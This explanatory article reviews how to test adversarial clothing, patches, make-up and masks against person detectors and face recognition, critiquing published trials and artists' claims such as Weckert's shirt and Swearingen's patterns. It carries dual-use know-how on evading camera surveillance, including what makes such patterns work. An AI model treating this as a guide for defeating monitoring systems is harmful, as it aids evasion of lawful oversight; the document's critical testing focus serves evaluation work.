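Detections cluster in real footage. The clothes that Zhou and colleagues filmed evaded detection in 86% of frames, and 40% of the three-second clips contained no detections. If detections were independent from frame to frame, almost every clip would have contained at least one. A tester therefore can't calculate the success rate per walk from the rate per frame and has to measure both.

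The next table shows how test results might look for one path. The numbers are invented, and each cell covers 20 walks.

| Shirt | Day: frames detected | Day: walks with alarm | Dusk: frames detected | Dusk: walks with alarm | Night: frames detected | Night: walks with alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 20 | 80% | 20 | 90% | 20 |
| Random print | 88% | 20 | 66% | 19 | 87% | 20 |
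| Computed pattern | 30% | 14 | 40% | 17 | 86% | 20 |

By day, the pattern cuts detections by 69% compared with the plain shirt and by 66% compared with the random print, so nearly all of its effect comes from the computed arrangement. At dusk, the reductions are 50% and 39%. At night, the pattern does no better than the random print. Even by day, 14 of the 20 walks set off an alarm.

### What the 2026 survey asks authors to report

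Dela Cruz and colleagues list four things that an evaluation for surveillance should cover: whether the effect lasts over time, whether it holds on every type of sensor in use, how it varies with camera and distance, and how realistic the carrier is, since a large board and an ordinary-looking garment imply different threats. They also arrange tests as a ladder with five stages:

1. digital tests on a single model, counted per frame
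2. laboratory tests of a printed or wearable pattern at short range
3. changes of distance, camera and image processing
4. tracking and success over many frames
5. visible and thermal cameras together, including clothing that the wearer can switch on

By their account, most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. The procedure above reaches the fourth stage if the tester also saves the tracker's identity numbers. These matter because a patch such as PapMOT's can confuse the tracker while the detector still finds the wearer, and a test that counts only boxes would record the patch as a failure. The fifth stage is needed only at sites with thermal cameras.

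To strengthen weak defences, the survey recommends layered checks, such as software that flags sudden changes of identity or a disagreement between visible and thermal images. A pattern that defeats the detector might still set off one of these checks, so a test of the whole system should leave them running.

### Three published trials

| | Yan and colleagues, 2026 | Cao and colleagues, 2025 | Guesmi et al., 2024 |
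|---|---|---|---|
| Print | 24 cm square | A4 sheet on the chest | hand-held print, smooth or crumpled |
| Range | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m | 20 m down to contact | several distances |
| Footage | 20 trials per setting | video from a moving car | 100 pictures of one person |
| Comparison | no patch | blank paper, three older patches | no patch, one older patch |
| Result | strongest at 1 to 1.5 m | longest gap in detection 2.3 s | 75% smooth, 65% crumpled |

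Yan and colleagues tested their transferable patch at three distances and three body angles (straight ahead and 30 degrees to either side), with 20 trials per setting and 180 in all. The patch worked best from the front and at 1 to 1.5 m, and they conclude that it tolerates moderate changes in distance. Twenty trials are too few to rank the settings closely. Even if the patch worked equally well at two distances, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 18 successes versus 14 in about a quarter of such comparisons.

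The short range is the bigger problem, even allowing for the smaller print. Through the example camera's lens, a 24 cm print at 1.5 m covers as many pixels as a 40 cm print at 2.5 m, but the walker never comes that close. The team also reports that the detector failed completely when volunteers wore the patch in offices and corridors, but gives no counts for those scenes.

Cao and colleagues came closer to a test per walk. In their trial from a slowly approaching car, they filmed with an iPhone 15 Pro at 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second, and made the control run with blank paper on the same road in the same time window. Instead of a rate per frame, they reported the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found nobody:

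| Patch | Longest gap in detection |
|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | 12 frames, 0.40 s |
| NAP, a natural-looking patch | 5 frames, 0.17 s |
| T-SEA | 9 frames, 0.30 s |
| New patch | 69 frames, 2.30 s |

At about 7 km/h, the drive from 20 m takes about ten seconds, or some 310 frames. The long gap in detection came at the end, once the car was within about 4 m. The team deliberately concentrated on this part of the approach, which is the dangerous part for a driver. The earlier part matters just as much to a surveillance operator, because a detection at 15 m has already raised the alarm. No gap farther out lasted longer than 2.3 seconds, but the figures do not show how often the detector missed the person there.

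The 65% success rate that Guesmi et al. report for DAP is against YOLOv3-tiny, a model small enough to run inside smart cameras. They measured it on 100 pictures of one person holding a printed patch, which they had crumpled to imitate creased cloth. If the pictures were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 74%. The smooth print reached 75%, so the ten-point loss from creasing could be partly chance. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a detection rate of 45% for a patch with creases and rotation, which would mean a success rate of 55%.

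The result on the larger detector, YOLOv7, is more informative about the step from file to print. The patch hid people 82% of the time in digital tests and 52% of the time in pictures of the printed patch. Because the detector was the same, the 30-point drop comes from printing, the camera, the way the person held the patch and the choice of pictures, though the trial does not show how much each contributed.

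The researchers did not compare the pattern with a random print in any of the three physical trials, and they did not report results for dusk and night separately. Huang and colleagues also did not report a rate per walk for their Hikvision trial.

### Make-up and masks against face recognition

Some attacks have worked on people walking past real cameras. In 2021, two groups of researchers filmed volunteers in corridors to test attacks on face recognition, a different task from person detection. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues computed where to apply ordinary-looking make-up so that the recognition model ArcFace would no longer identify the wearer. They tested this on twenty people, using two cameras and several angles and kinds of light.

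| Condition | Frames in which the system identified the person |
|---|---|
| No make-up | 47.57% |
| Random make-up | 33.73% |
| Computed make-up | 1.22% |

Randomly placed make-up lowered the identification rate by about 14 points, and the computed placement lowered it by another 33. Even without make-up, the system identified the face in fewer than half of the frames.

In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues printed a computed pattern on fabric face masks and measured the share of people identified instead of the share of frames. The face recognition system identified 3.34% of the participants who wore the computed mask, compared with at least 83.34% for each of the other masks they tried. Counting people is closer to what an operator cares about, since one good frame may be enough to identify someone.

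These results are good evidence that a computed pattern can survive printing, movement and a real camera, but they apply only partly to shirts. Face recognition needs many more pixels on the person than person detection does, so its cameras must be close or have a narrow view, both of which preserve a pattern. The attack also covers much of the area the system depends on, whereas a shirt leaves the head and limbs uncovered.

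### Simon Weckert's shirt

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a button-down shirt with blurred green and pink shapes in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. The cameras' software classifies what people do. The shirt drew wide press coverage in August and September 2026.

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes a demonstration in which he stood in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The detector, a version of the open-source YOLO family, drew a box labelled "person" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He repeated this with the same result.

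The demonstration includes one useful control, the same person in the same place without the shirt, but it lacks a second, an ordinary shirt held the same way. Holding up any cloth hides the torso and probably the arms, and the second control would show how much of the effect came from that. Koebler gives no distance, and a shirt held flat has fewer folds than one worn while walking.

Weckert's own claims are narrower than some of the headlines. The summary of *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* (Ravenscroft, 2026) describes a shirt that AI video systems cannot detect. Reuter (2026), in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, attributes the claimed effect on YOLO to the artist and stresses that he cares more about criticising the technology than about the trick. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) writes that results depend on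 the model, distance, angle and lighting, that he makes no claim about any government system, and that the shirt is "not a promise of anonymity". He told Koebler that he could not say for certain whether it works on the cameras at Kottbusser Tor, because the police have not disclosed which software they use.

Nobody outside the police can therefore carry out the first step of the procedure at Kottbusser Tor. A tester could instead film the shirt in the same square with a similar camera and run YOLO on the video. Weckert has done something similar, and his website has footage in which the software labels every passer-by as a person except the wearer. The labels on the passers-by show that the detector worked in that scene, but they are different people at different distances, so they cannot replace a comparison with the same wearer in plain clothes. Several other pictures on the site are labelled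 "KI generiert" (AI-generated), so they are not evidence of how the shirt performs.

Weckert trained the pattern with the open-source system of Hu and colleagues, who designed the texture that repeats across the cloth. Garments with that texture lost much of their effect when the wearer walked, and some of it with distance. Weckert's version may do better or worse, but given these results, the test to ask for is one with people walking 10 m or more from the camera.

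Weckert also plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO, which suggests that a pattern made for one version may not work on the next. A buyer would need to know which version the shirt was made for and which one the camera's software uses.

### Bill Swearingen's noRecognition patterns

Bill Swearingen presented his noRecognition patterns at the hacker conference Def Con in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026. According to Fast Company Middle East, the clothing line includes a T-shirt, a sweatshirt, a cloth tube that can serve as a neck gaiter, stickers and patches. A crowdfunding campaign with a goal of $5,000 had raised more than $40,000, which Swearingen intends to spend on fabric, cameras and computing.

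He says he has beaten every model he tested and calls beating a single one "a solved problem", but he is still looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. That second goal matters more for an ordinary camera, because the wearer usually doesn't know which detector it uses. The phrase "beating a model" also doesn't specify whether the pattern was a file or a print, how far away the camera stood, or whether the wearer stayed hidden for a whole walk.

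The products differ greatly in size, so one success rate cannot describe them all and each would need its own test. A sticker 10 cm wide covers about three pixels of the example detector's input at 10 m, while a sweatshirt printed all over covers most of the upper body.

A test should also include every function that the site uses, with a separate count for each. Much of the coverage of adversarial clothing uses the term "facial recognition", as does the title of Shared Security Podcast's August 2026 interview with Swearingen, *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* But a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector leaves the face uncovered, and a system that searches for faces directly may still recognise it.

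The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that such clothing is mostly "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He sees no reason to trust it without serious testing, and points out that even a tested garment may stop working when the recognition software changes. A test result should therefore include the date and the versions of the camera's firmware and the detector, and the garment should be retested after an update to either one.
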